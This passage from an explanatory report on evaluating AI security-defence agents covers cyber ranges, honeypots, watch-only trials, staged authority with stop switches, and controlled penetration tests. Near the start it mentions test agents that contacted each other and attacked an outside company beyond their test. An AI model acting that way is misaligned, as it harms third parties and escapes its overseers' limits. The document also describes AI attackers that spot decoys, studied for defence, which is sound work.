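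The alarm should sound at the first unexpected contact between agents, even if nothing has yet left the range. The OpenAI agents first contacted each other on the evening of July 8 and began attacking Hugging Face on July 11, so an alarm at first contact would have left more than two days to end the test.

Cutting off the internet weakens the attacker somewhat, because it can't look up technical information, but it also prevents the attacker from cheating by finding published solutions. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a team of agents appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags on a commercial training network, but the researchers could verify only 14 because the team had found solutions online. The evaluator can put ordinary technical manuals, but not solutions, inside the range.

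The owner should test the containment before testing the defender. A harmless program can try to reach an outside address from every machine in the range, including those that hold the logs, and each attempt should fail and set off an alarm. AISI's router fault shows that even specialists make configuration mistakes. The first real run should use one agent for a short time, with somebody watching, before the owner adds more agents or leaves them running overnight.

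## Let the agent meet real attackers without putting assets at risk

Even strong test attackers pursue goals that an evaluator chose, while real intruders pick their own targets and timing, and some use methods that no test includes. An agent can face real intruders at low risk in two settings. On a decoy system, it can act against them with nothing valuable at risk. In a watch-only trial, it reads live data from the working network but cannot act on that network.

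### How a learned agent runs a decoy

The simplest decoys send canned replies to anyone who connects. They are safe to run but easy to recognize. A decoy can also be a real computer with a weak password, which is far more convincing but easier for an intruder to use to attack somebody else. Cowrie, a popular open-source decoy, falls between the two. It lets intruders log in and type Linux commands but fakes most of the results.

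*A Comparison of an Adaptive Self-Guarded Honeypot with Conventional Honeypots* (2022), from the University of Namur, describes Asgard, a learned agent that runs a real Linux machine as a decoy. The agent chooses whether to allow each command the intruder types, block it or substitute something else. It has the conflicting goals of collecting the intruder's tools and keeping the intruder from completely taking over the machine.

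Asgard uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps an estimate, *q*(*s*, *a*), of the future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. Here the situation is the command the intruder has just typed. After each choice, the agent updates its estimate:

*q*(*s*, *a*) ← *q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *q*(*s*, *a*)]

The reward is *r*, the next command is *s*′, and the maximum is over *a*′, the agent's possible responses to that command. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less, and α sets how fast the estimate changes. Suppose the agent's estimate for allowing a download is 2. It allows one and earns a reward of 1, and its estimate for the best response to the next command is 3. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the new estimate for allowing a download is 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 2.7 − 2) = 2.17.

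The agent's reward has to reflect both goals, collecting attack data and protecting the system. Asgard's reward depends on the intruder's command and the agent's own action. In a variant called Midgard, the reward depends only on the command. Midgard therefore earns the same immediate reward whether it blocks a malicious program or lets it run, which does little to encourage self-protection. In a real deployment, Asgard collected better data than Cowrie and limited the damage by blocking or substituting malicious programs.

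These agents are designed to study intruders, not to protect a company. To test a company's own defender, the evaluator can put it in charge of a few decoy machines that run the organization's usual monitoring software, and leave some identical decoys undefended for comparison. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to a decoy, so the evaluator can treat every login as hostile and measure how many intrusions the agent contains and how quickly. But without legitimate users, the test can't measure false positives or how much the agent disrupts normal work.

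### Who attacks a decoy

*SoK: Honeypots & LLMs, More Than the Sum of Their Parts?* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) reviews decoys that use language models to imitate a computer's replies. In one three-week internet deployment, 99.2% of the activity came from simple scanning scripts. Among the remaining attacks, the average session lasted 5.83 commands on the best language-model decoy and 2.96 on the conventional decoy Cowrie. A four-week deployment of another language-model decoy, HoneyGPT, drew six attack techniques that Cowrie did not.

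The longer sessions are an improvement, but six commands is still a short intrusion. The example intruder on the eight-machine network needed more than six to reach the database. A short session is also hard to interpret, because the intruder may have recognized the decoy or may have been a script that had finished running.

A larger deployment in 2026 had the same problem. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes four decoys on the internet that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. Over 84 days, the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most were automated attempts to find such systems and list their models, although some visitors tried to install cryptocurrency miners or manipulate the model. The decoys gave fixed or rule-based replies, so the study measured attackers' behavior but did not test a learned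 agent.

The number of interactions greatly overstates the amount of evidence. The typical address sent two or three requests to a decoy, while one sent 63,690, over a fifth of the total. An agent that handled that one address correctly would seem to have passed tens of thousands of tests. Elzer and colleagues also describe HIVE-AI, which uses language models to analyze the attacks its decoys capture. It collected 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days, but at only one site.

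Training can lead an agent to favor this noise. *An Adaptive Multi-Layered Honeynet Architecture for Threat Behavior Analysis via Deep Learning* (Möller, 2025) describes a prototype that decides when to move a visitor from a simple sensor to a full decoy. Its reward is the number of log entries the visitor generates after the move, so a noisy script can produce a higher reward than a skilled intruder who types a few important commands. Möller points out this flaw, and also did not have enough live data to test the system in the field.

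### Why careful attackers are missing

The mix of attackers a decoy attracts can make a weak agent look strong. Suppose an agent catches 99% of scripted attacks but only 40% of skilled ones. If 99.2% of the decoy's attackers are scripts, the agent catches 98.5% overall. It would catch only 69.5% of serious intrusions at the company if half of them were skilled and the rest scripted. More weeks of decoy data would make the 98.5% estimate more precise but wouldn't move it closer to 69.5%.

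Skilled attackers are also more likely to recognize a decoy and leave. Bridges and colleagues list several lasting giveaways, including default settings, unnatural response times and functions that don't work. One research group used 20 signatures of default replies to find more than 19,000 decoys on the internet. A language model can invent more convincing files, but it can't perform a real download. If an intruder tells the decoy to fetch a file from the intruder's own server, the decoy may report success even though the server received no request.

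AI attackers can learn these giveaways from a prompt. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) tested two versions of an attack agent in a laboratory. Both had the same models and tools, but one also received a list of known giveaways and what they meant. Across 1,544 attack reports, the uninformed version identified 19% of decoys and the informed version 97%. The informed version mistook a real service for a decoy 0.7% of the time. Both versions saw the giveaways about equally often, but the uninformed one rarely recognized what they meant.

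The 97% figure is probably too high for custom decoys, because the test used well-known open-source ones and the prompt described their published giveaways. Still, an evaluator should assume that a careful attacker can identify any decoy left on its default settings.

Cordeiro and colleagues also attacked the decoys after identifying them. One malformed message froze Conpot, which imitates industrial controllers, but its network ports still appeared open and its log showed nothing unusual. An evaluator might mistake a frozen decoy for one that nobody is attacking, so the automatic health check should send a complete request and verify the answer.

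Some researchers test decoys with AI attackers because live deployments produce so little useful data. In *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026), AI attackers sent an average of 78.5 requests to language-model decoys, compared with 30.7 to rule-based ones. In most cases they identified well under 40% of the language-model decoys. Such tests are a good way to improve a decoy before deployment, but they leave out the real attackers that decoys are meant to attract.

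An evaluator can reduce the bias by reporting scans separately from intrusions that get past the login. Decoys inside the company's network also help. An intruder who finds one has already passed the outer defenses, so these visits are rarer but much more relevant.

### Diverting attackers from a real application

Another way to reach attackers who wouldn't choose a decoy is to let them approach a real application and then move them to a copy. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement in November. Before an attack, language-model agents read the application's source code, predict its weak points, and plan fake pages and passwords. A program with fixed rules then monitors each visitor. Anyone who uses a fake password, opens a fake page or attacks a predicted weak point is treated as a confirmed attacker, and all their later requests go to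 an isolated copy with its own storage and invented secrets.

The attackers in the study were two test agents, not real intruders. One was Claude Opus 4.8, and the other was ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions earlier in the year. The table shows the number of tasks on which an attack succeeded.

| Attacker and tasks | Real application, no defense | Real application, with diversion | Copy, with diversion |
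|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The last column shows that many of ARTEX's attacks still worked when diverted, but on the copy. That makes the copy a promising place to test a defender, which could isolate or restart machines there without affecting customers. Roh and colleagues tried a language-model responder that planted new lures on the copy during an attack, but found no significant benefit.

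The zeros are less certain than they look. Only 31 of the 40 diverted runs in the middle row were valid, and the study ran each task only once per defense. On the 30 tasks where ARTEX had beaten the undefended application and the diverted run was valid, the results are compatible with an attack success rate of up to 11.6%. The study also gave each attacker its own connection, but on the internet, an attacker who changed addresses would look like a new visitor and return to the real application.

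Diversion leaves the real application at some risk, because an attacker's first requests still go there. On the original 40 tasks, the program needed a median of six requests to confirm ARTEX, and in two runs attack attempts reached the real application before confirmation. The program could also divert a customer by mistake, and that customer's orders would then go to the copy. It never diverted a harmless test visitor in 117 runs, but that visitor only followed links and never logged in or uploaded anything. The program has no way to return wrongly diverted customers, so an evaluator would have to add one before using the system on live traffic.

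### Keeping a captured decoy from attacking others

An intruder who controls a decoy can use it against other people, and the decoy's owner has a duty to prevent that. Even a decoy that fakes most commands can be dangerous. *CVE-2025-34469 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in versions of the Cowrie decoy before 2.9.0. Their imitation of two download commands made real web requests to any address the intruder chose, with no rate limit. An intruder could use the decoy to flood a stranger's website with traffic that appeared to come from the decoy's owner.

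Updates fix this flaw only if owners install them. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet survey of 7,605 decoys, 27% of which had gone 31 months without an update.

The safest rule is to block all traffic that the decoy starts, using a firewall that neither the intruder nor the agent can change. But this makes the decoy easier to recognize. A compromise is to send download requests through a separate machine that fetches a limited number of files for analysis and refuses everything else. The owner should disconnect the decoy automatically if it exceeds its limits, and rebuild it from a clean copy after each intrusion. The decoy, like a cyber range, should contain no real passwords or customer data. The agent's account should work only on the decoys.

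These limits can't depend on what the agent has learned. An agent like Asgard sometimes chooses actions at random to find better ones, and one of those choices could let an attack tool run. *An Adaptive Self-guarded and Risk-Aware Honeypot using DRL* (2025) proposes grading commands on five levels of risk, where earlier systems only separated severe from non-severe ones. Finer grades may help the agent choose, but the firewall still has to stop commands the agent grades wrongly.

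### How to run a watch-only trial

In a watch-only trial, the agent receives each alert when the analysts do. It records its verdict and the action it would take, but its account can only read data. The evaluator stores each record with the time and the agent's version, so that nobody can revise a verdict after the outcome is known.

The evaluator should set the end date and the pass mark before reading any results. Suppose the agent needs a precision of 90% to pass, but its true precision is 80%. There is still a 33% chance that its first five alarms are all correct, so an evaluator who checks after every alarm and stops when the result looks good would pass many bad agents. The evaluator can stop early if the agent is causing harm, but not because it is doing well.

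*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) gives an example of following such rules. Wu's program checked the output of a working language-model system for errors disguised as plausible text, so it was not a security agent. Its first run in shadow mode exposed a recurring false positive, which Wu fixed before a 26-day trial with criteria set in advance. The program passed and went into service. It raised no alarms in the next 12 days of observation, so Wu reported its precision as undefined and did not count the quiet period as a success.

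Silence can also mean that the agent is broken. During development, one of Wu's connections between the program and the live system did nothing and produced no error. An evaluator can catch this by sending the agent a harmless daily test alert with a known answer.

The analysts must not see the agent's verdicts before they record their own. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured how much an agent's verdicts influence people. Analysts in the study received some malicious emails that the agent had supposedly judged harmless, along with a plausible explanation for that verdict. They missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts who had no access to the agent. If analysts can see the verdicts during a trial, their agreement with the agent partly reflects its influence on them.

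When the agent's verdicts are hidden, the analysts can miss an attack that the agent caught. A separate reviewer should therefore see the agent's serious alarms as they arrive and pass on any that look real as soon as the analysts have recorded a verdict or a short time limit has expired. The trial delays these warnings, but the organization still learns of attacks that its existing process would have missed.

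### Auditing the alerts that both dismissed

Disagreements between the agent and the analysts are easy to find and investigate, but an attack that both dismissed leaves no disagreement to find. Suppose a trial covers 60,000 alerts, and later investigation finds 20 real attacks, with one alert each, among the alerts that the agent or an analyst escalated.

| | Analysts escalated | Analysts dismissed |
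|---|---|---|
| Agent escalated | 12 real attacks | 3 real attacks |
| Agent dismissed | 5 real attacks | Unknown number in 59,000 alerts |

The agent caught 15 of the 20 known attacks, so its recall seems to be 75%. To check the unknown group, auditors examine a random sample of 1,000 and find no attacks. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the group, or about 177, could still be attacks, so the agent's true recall could be as low as 8%. To rule out five or more missed attacks with 95% confidence, the auditors would have to examine about 45% of the group.

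A common way to estimate the total number of attacks, using the overlap between two observers, probably gives too low a number here. The agent caught 15 attacks, the analysts caught 17, and both caught the same 12, so the estimate is 15 × 17 / 12, or about 21. They caught 20 different attacks between them, which would leave only one unseen. But the method assumes that the agent and the analysts miss attacks independently. They read the same logs and often trust the same tools, so they probably miss many of the same attacks.

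Auditors can learn more from the same effort by sampling unusual alerts more heavily. If 2,000 of the dismissed alerts are of rare types, they might examine 500 of those and 500 of the 57,000 common ones. Each attack they find among the rare alerts then counts as four, and each one among the common alerts counts as 114. They still need the random sample of common alerts, because without it the audit would find only the kinds of attack they expected.

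The auditors should not be the analysts who dismissed the alerts, and should not see either verdict. Mixing in some alerts from known attacks shows how often the auditors miss an attack. The audit is worthwhile because these agents are known to dismiss alerts wrongly, as Tsegai and colleagues found in their replay tests.

### Evidence from security teams

Bono's trial is the strongest experiment on an agent of this kind. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps* (Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, from a February 2026 workshop at the NDSS security conference) tested another agent on real tickets. Elastic, a security software company, has published results from its own operations center. None of the three was a watch-only trial with hidden verdicts on a live queue.

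| Study | Who ran it | What was live |
|---|---|---|
| Bono | Microsoft, which sells the agent, with 167 outside analysts | Nothing; analysts judged real emails from the past in an online survey |
| Banstola and colleagues | The two researchers who built the tool, working as junior analysts at a university | Real tickets and the center's own search tools; the agent only wrote reports |
| Elastic | The vendor's own security staff | The alert queue, the agents and the analysts' decisions; analysts saw the verdicts |

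Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent sorts emails that employees report as suspicious. In the experiment, Bono randomly assigned the analysts to three groups. The first worked without the agent, the second saw its verdicts and explanations, and the third got a queue that listed the agent's suspected attacks first, with no mention of the agent. Each analyst judged 25 emails from a pool of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported.

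With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes that the agent closes every email it classifies as harmless, as the product does. Shortening the queue this way accounts for 83% of the gain, more than any improvement in the analysts' decisions.

It also assumes that the agent makes no mistakes. The agent judged all 93 emails correctly, but only 11 were malicious, so its true miss rate could be as high as 24%. In Microsoft's tests on larger samples, precision and recall were about 80%. When Bono assumed 80% for both, the gain fell to 5.0 times, and to 3.1 times if a fifth of the emails were malicious. At that accuracy, the analysts and the agent together caught 70% of malicious emails, compared with 79% for analysts alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

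Bono concludes that having analysts check the emails the agent has dismissed achieves little, because they tend to agree with it. The experiment supports this for analysts who see the agent's verdict. Analysts who worked without the agent caught 83% of the planted misses, so checking emails without seeing the verdicts would find many more errors. It would also take more time, because those analysts wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails, compared with 14% for analysts who saw the verdicts.

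Banstola and colleagues worked through eight real tickets from the University of South Florida's operations center, each once by hand and once with their agent. They report that the agent cut the time by about 40%, though the times they list add up to a 36% reduction. Familiarity with the ticket had a large effect. Using the agent took 56% less time when the researchers had already worked the ticket by hand, but only 4% less when they used the agent first. Comparing only first attempts gives a 37% reduction, though that compares four tickets with four different ones.

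A trial should record the agent's proposed actions as well as its verdicts, as one error shows. After an alert about a possible attack on a database through a web server, the agent called the activity malicious and recommended isolating the machine and blocking the visitor's address. When a researcher told it to check the actual traffic, the agent found a request for an image with the word "Reverse" in its filename and changed its verdict to a likely false positive. If it had been allowed to act on its first verdict, it might have taken a public web server offline.

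Banstola and colleagues also cite two larger field studies. AACT, a system that learned from analysts' past decisions, cut the workload at a real operations center by more than 60%. In the other study, analysts sent more than 3,000 queries to language models over ten months, mostly to get explanations, scripts and summaries, and seldom to make decisions. Both studies show that analysts can use such tools in daily work, but the drop in workload doesn't show how many attacks AACT dismissed.

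Elastic reports that its agents' verdicts went from 60% to 92% correct after it gave them more background, including how analysts had closed similar cases in the previous 30 days. It counts a verdict as correct when it agrees with the analyst's reason for closing the case. But analysts see the agent's verdict first and can accept it and close the case with one button, so some of the increase may come from agents and analysts copying each other.

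A high rate of agreement can also hide missed attacks. In Elastic's example, a detection rule has fired 50 times, and 48 of those alerts were false positives. An agent that dismissed all 50 alerts would be 96% correct and would miss both attacks. The analysts do seem to find the newer summaries more useful, since they had stopped reading the old ones, but a random set of cases with hidden verdicts would be better evidence of accuracy.

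### What watching cannot show

Analysts' verdicts are imperfect labels even when nobody influences them. In Bono's trial, analysts without the agent had an average recall of 79% and a precision of 42% when experts checked their answers. If a perfect agent were scored against those analysts, the two figures would swap, and it would appear to have a precision of 79% and a recall of 42%. An organization's own staff may do better than outsiders working through a survey. Still, experts should settle disagreements between the agent and the analysts before an evaluator counts them as the agent's errors.

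A short trial may also include no serious intrusions. If they happen five times a year, a 30-day trial has a 66% chance of including none, so it can estimate the agent's false positive rate but often can't estimate its recall.

The largest gap is in the effects of the agent's actions. If the agent proposes isolating a server, we can get a rough minimum for the disruption from the log of how many people were using it at that moment, but we can't tell which other services would have failed, how staff would have worked around the problem, or what an intruder would have done next. Importance weighting can't estimate these effects if nobody took that action during the trial.

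The agent's later proposals are also hard to count. If it recommends isolating a compromised machine and nobody does so, the machine keeps raising alerts and the agent may repeat its advice 40 times. If the agent could act, it would have isolated the machine once and then faced a different situation. The evaluator can choose to count only the first proposal in each incident, but everything the agent observes after that still comes from a network on which it did nothing. Only a trial that gives the agent some real authority can show whether the isolation would have stopped the intruder, and how much disruption it would have caused.

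## Give the agent limited authority, then attack the live network under control

An agent under staged authority starts with a few reversible actions on the live network and gains more in steps. Its mistakes can now interrupt real work, so each step needs its own limits. Since serious intrusions are rare, the evaluator eventually has to stage attacks on the same network.

### Three stages of authority

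Governments now recommend this approach for AI agents of every kind. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, advises organizations to begin with low-risk tasks and widen an agent's access and independence in phases. It also advises them to keep evaluating the agent to decide when to expand or reduce its authority. The guidance doesn't give numbers for these decisions, so each organization has to choose its own.

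The table is an example for a company that has 2,000 office computers and will accept an average of at most one wrong isolation a day across all of them.

| | Suggestions | A few machines | Wider use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Proposes isolating a machine or blocking an address; an analyst approves each action | Isolates a machine or blocks its traffic with an address; proposes everything else | The same two actions; still only proposes actions on servers or accounts |
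| Where it can act | Any machine not on the protected list | 20 office computers of varied types | 200 office computers, then all 2,000 |
| Cap on actions | 10 an hour | 1 an hour, 3 a day | 3 an hour, 12 a day |
| Protected list | Login, name, time and backup servers, security tools, industrial controllers | The same, plus every machine outside the trial | The original list, updated whenever the network changes |
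| Automatic undo | After 4 hours, unless an analyst renews the action | After 30 minutes, unless an analyst confirms the action | After 30 minutes, unless an analyst confirms the action |
| Stop switch | Cancels the agent's login, from an account it cannot reach | The same, with someone on call whenever the agent can act | The same, with someone on call day and night |
| Advance if | At most 20 wrong isolation proposals in 30 days | 30 days without a reason to go back, and 60 rehearsed isolations all undone on time | On 200 machines, at most 6 wrong isolations in 30 days |
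| Go back if | Analysts cannot keep up with the proposals | Two wrong isolations in 30 days, a late undo, or any action on a protected machine | On 2,000 machines, more than 10 wrong isolations in a week; on any number, a late undo or an action on a protected machine |

A separate program should carry out the agent's commands and enforce the cap and the protected list, because an agent that controls its own limits can remove them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise say that people must decide which actions need approval, and that agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs.

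The cap protects against bursts of errors, such as when a software update makes hundreds of machines look hostile at once, but it does little about errors that are spread out. Four wrong isolations spread over a day would never reach a cap of three an hour, so the evaluator has to count those separately.

Automatic undo limits the damage from a mistake that nobody notices. It can also reconnect a machine that an intruder controls, so the program should call the analyst on duty before the timer runs out. If nobody answers, the company is roughly where it would have been without the agent, although the intruder may have learned how long an isolation lasts. Automatic undo works only for actions that software can reverse. Prinos and Brush had to release contained users by hand in Microsoft Defender, so in that product the agent should only propose containing a user.

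Stopping the agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls for controls that halt an agent quickly and restore the last known safe state. Staff also need a list of every isolation and block a security agent has in force, stored where the agent can't alter it, so they can review each one. Reversing all of them at once might release an intruder. Vallabhaneni and colleagues describe a switch that returns their system to simple rule-based logging in under a minute, but they don't report testing it. The organization's older defenses must keep running throughout, because otherwise an attacker could leave the network undefended by provoking enough errors to get the agent switched off.

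### How long approval takes

The suggestion stage works only if people respond quickly. Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median of 6.3 seconds for a cycle that supposedly includes human approval, but the steps they timed end when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen. An evaluator should time the whole process, including at night and on weekends. The example intrusion on the eight-machine network took about eight minutes, so an approval that takes ten minutes would come too late.

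An analyst who approves everything is fast but provides no check on the agent. To test for this, the evaluator can plant a few wrong proposals, make sure that approving them has no effect, and count how many the analyst approves. A separate reviewer should count the agent's own errors by judging its proposals without seeing its explanations.

Official advice is stricter than the second stage in the table. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Isolating a machine changes its state, so read literally, this advice would keep every agent at the suggestion stage. But the guidance also describes AI carrying out several response plans at once, at machine speed, while people oversee the high-impact decisions. One way to reconcile the two is for people to approve a narrow action in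 advance, such as isolating an office computer for 30 minutes, and let the agent decide when to use it. This is fast enough to stop a quick intrusion. But the agent is most likely to be wrong about when to act, so the organization needs to know its error rate first.

### Audit first, then block

Microsoft says that about 30 days in audit mode, without blocking, should provide a good baseline for the rules in its Defender products. It recommends that large organizations then expand in "rings", or growing groups of devices. In the first ring, administrators turn on all the rules in audit mode, review what the rules would have blocked, and add exceptions for legitimate programs. Once they are confident in one ring, they repeat the process in the next, larger one.

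An intermediate setting, warn mode, blocks an activity but lets the user unblock it for 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Implement attack surface reduction rules*. This lets honest users keep working, but an intruder who controls a user's session might also be able to unblock the activity.

The 30-day rule has exceptions. Microsoft says customers can typically turn on three standard rules in block mode without an audit. One of them, the rule against stealing passwords from memory, fired mostly on routine Windows activity when Prinos and Brush tested it. Microsoft calls this rule "especially noisy" and warns that another of the three needs extensive testing at companies that use its device management software. An evaluator giving a new agent control of these rules should audit all of them.

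Microsoft also instructs customers to prepare for the test by disabling any related rules that are already blocking or warning. They then lose that protection for the length of the audit. Where possible, it's safer to leave existing rules in place and audit only the new ones.

A month of auditing covers one payroll run and one month-end closing, but may miss work that happens quarterly or yearly. It also limits how often the defender can change. Prinos and Brush call the 30-day cycle a budget because a company can safely introduce only a limited number of changes in each cycle. In their laboratory, an agent could choose new rules after every attack. If each round of changes needed a 30-day audit, the agent could change its rules only about twelve times a year.

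Auditing also works better for a fixed rule than for an agent. If a rule would have blocked a payroll program in audit mode, it will block that program when the company turns the rule on. An agent's log is less reliable after the agent proposes its first action, as in any watch-only trial.

### What a trial on 20 machines can show

Suppose an agent wrongly isolates 0.2% of machines a day. A trial on 20 machines for 30 days covers 600 machine-days, so the expected number of wrong isolations is 600 × 0.002 = 1.2. The chance of seeing none is 0.998⁶⁰⁰, or about 30%. If the company then puts the agent on 2,000 machines, the agent will wrongly isolate an average of four machines a day, or 120 a month.

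If the trial runs for 600 machine-days without a wrong isolation, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/600, or 0.5% per machine per day. At that rate, 2,000 machines would have ten wrong isolations a day. To show that the company would have fewer than one a day, the trial would have to run without an error for about 6,000 machine-days, which would take 300 days on 20 machines.

The rule for demoting the agent doesn't help much at this size either. An agent with the example's error rate has only a 34% chance of making two or more wrong isolations in the month, so the rule usually wouldn't demote it.

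The suggestion stage measures the error rate much better, because the agent can make proposals about all 2,000 machines while people block its mistakes. Thirty days cover 60,000 machine-days, in which the example agent would make about 120 wrong proposals. If an agent makes 20 or fewer, the 95% upper bound on its rate is just below one wrong proposal a day, which is the basis for the pass mark in the table.

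The 20-machine trial tests what happens after the agent acts. It can show whether the undo works, whether the help desk knows whom to call, and whether isolating an ordinary-looking computer breaks something else. Since the agent may isolate only one or two machines in a month, the evaluator should trigger extra isolations as rehearsals, at times agreed with the users. If the undo works in all 60 rehearsals, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 5%.

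The intermediate step, on 200 machines, rechecks the error rate now that the agent's actions have consequences. The example agent would average 12 wrong isolations a month there and would have only a 5% chance of passing, which requires six or fewer. An agent that just met the company's limit would average three and pass 97% of the time.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but one unusual update might cause an agent to isolate every machine that receives it. An evaluator who tests the agent on twenty identical office computers would learn little about how it handles laptops, laboratory machines or warehouse computers. The trial should therefore include varied machines, even if this makes the first errors more likely.

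### Why randomizing by machine fails

An evaluator might test whether the agent reduces damage by putting it on a random half of the machines and comparing the two halves. This works when what happens to one machine doesn't affect the others, but intruders move between machines. Vallabhaneni and colleagues point out that isolating a machine may cut off an attacker or only make the attacker move elsewhere.

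Suppose an intruder would take over 20 of a company's 100 machines without the agent. The evaluator puts the agent on 50 of them, and two very different results are possible:

| | Machines with the agent | Machines without it | Apparent reduction | Actual reduction in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops the intruder early | 3 taken | 5 taken | 40% | 60% |
| The intruder avoids the agent | 2 taken | 18 taken | 89% | None |

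If the agent also protects machines that don't have it, comparing machines with and without it understates its benefit. If the agent only sends the intruder to unprotected machines, the comparison makes a useless defense look effective. The evaluator can't correct for either error without knowing how the intruder chose its targets.

Randomizing by machine is more useful for measuring disruption, because an agent that wrongly isolates an office computer mostly disrupts that computer's user. This method fails for servers, since many people in both groups may depend on the same one.

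### What randomizing by site costs

The evaluator can avoid much of the problem by randomizing whole sites, such as separate branch offices, so that either every machine at a site has the agent or none does. But sites that share login servers or administrators' accounts are not really separate, since an intruder can use them to move from one site to another.

Randomizing by site also leaves far fewer independent observations. Suppose 20 sites have 100 machines each, and the correlation between results on machines at the same site is 0.05. The 2,000 machines then count as only 336 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for families of attacks.

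The shortage is worse for intrusions. Suppose the company normally has five damaging intrusions a year, spread evenly across its sites, and the agent would prevent 80% of them. If the agent ran at half the sites, those sites would average 0.5 damaging intrusions a year and the others 2.5. The company would have to run this comparison for about six years to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, and it would probably have replaced the agent many times by then.

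A company can instead introduce the agent at one site after another in random order, until every site has it, and compare each site with its own earlier results. But attacks and software change during the rollout, and an intruder may already be inside a site when the agent is installed. The company can measure the agent's effect on damage from intrusions much sooner by staging the same attacks at sites with and without it.

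### The ethics of a control group

People at the control sites may have their data stolen during the trial, and most of them won't know it's happening. The organization owes them at least its usual level of protection, so the control sites should keep every existing tool and analyst and go without only the new agent.

Withholding the agent from some sites is easier to justify while nobody knows whether it does more good than harm. Sites that have the agent also face a risk, since it might isolate a machine that a hospital ward needs. The evaluator should decide in advance what evidence would end the trial, and have someone outside the project check for it and stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse.

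If the agent discovers an attack, the organization should warn the control sites immediately. This will reduce the agent's measured benefit, because the control sites will use the warning to protect themselves. An evaluator who finds that unacceptable should test the agent on a cyber range instead.

### Testing banks with realistic attacks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires some financial companies to undergo controlled attacks on their live systems. This is called threat-led penetration testing because testers imitate attackers who are likely to target that company. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the technical standards, which apply to the most important banks, payment companies, exchanges and insurers, unless the authorities decide that a test isn't justified. These companies generally have to test at least every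 three years, according to the security company Blaze Infosec.

A small control team inside the company manages the test under a code name. The only others who know about it are the company's board, the testers, the firm that researches likely attackers and the supervising authority. The security staff aren't told, because they would probably be more alert than usual if they knew. If they detect the attack, the control team finds out and can keep the response from escalating.

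The company proposes which critical functions to test. It considers how much its own business and the wider financial system depend on each function, whether another company could take over, and what is known about threats to it. The authority must approve the choice. An outside research firm then suggests attacks, and the head of the control team picks at least three. At most one of these can be based on an imagined future threat instead of a known one. The testers try to reach agreed targets inside the systems that support the chosen functions.

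The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers report progress every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them information or access so they can try the next step. The testers may not destroy equipment without authorization, make uncontrolled changes, deliberately interrupt a critical function or attack systems outside the agreed scope. Afterwards, they must remove their tools and securely delete any passwords they obtained.

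Under the regulation, the head of the control team may suspend a test in exceptional circumstances, when it risks harming data, damaging equipment or disrupting critical services. As a last resort, and with the authority's approval, the testers and security staff can continue the test together openly. The regulation doesn't list events that automatically end a test, so an evaluator should add definite stopping conditions, such as a critical service slowing beyond a set limit, a tester reaching a system outside the scope, or any sign of a real intruder.

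### Adding a learned defender to the test

The regulation was written mainly with human defenders in mind, but the European Commission requires the control team to consider the harm the defense itself might do. This risk is greater when the defender is an agent, because it could isolate a payment server seconds after detecting the testers. The control team therefore needs to see the agent's actions live and have access to its stop switch. The team should not mark the testers' addresses as harmless, because the agent would then ignore the attack.

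The testers should log every action and its time. The control team can compare this log with new alerts and treat any suspicious activity missing from it as a possible real attack. The log also supplies the correct labels that live networks normally lack. The regulation requires the testers and security staff to meet a deadline of ten weeks after the attack phase for replaying what each side did. The evaluator can use the replay to learn when the agent first saw each step of the attack and why it acted or didn't.

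Evaluators should separately score any results that depend on the control team's help. If the agent blocks the testers at the first server and the control team then lets them in, the agent should get credit for that block, even if the testers later reach their target. The later steps still show how the agent would cope with an intruder who got past the first server some other way.

Stopping all three attacks would be weak statistical evidence, because the 95% upper bound on the agent's miss rate would still be 63%. A company that updates its agent every month would also go through about 36 versions between tests held three years apart. Between these large tests, the company can run short scripted attacks with harmless final steps on the machines where the agent already has authority.

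### AI agents and professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested attackers on a live university computer science network with about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Ten professionals, each paid $2,000, had up to ten hours of active work to find security flaws. The researchers compared them with six existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, a new system in which one program directs several AI agents and another checks their findings.

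Serious and technically difficult flaws earned more points. The better of two ARTEMIS versions reported 11 flaws, nine of them real, and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The other version also reported 11, but only six were real, and it came seventh. It cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with $59 for the better version.

People and AI agents missed different flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control Windows machines through a web page, but ARTEMIS missed it because it struggled with graphical interfaces. On another server, outdated encryption kept the professionals' browsers from loading a page, while ARTEMIS got in from the command line. The professionals found 49 different flaws between them, but no individual found more than 13. So when one tester finds no route past a defender, another may still find one.

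The study had several layers of protection:

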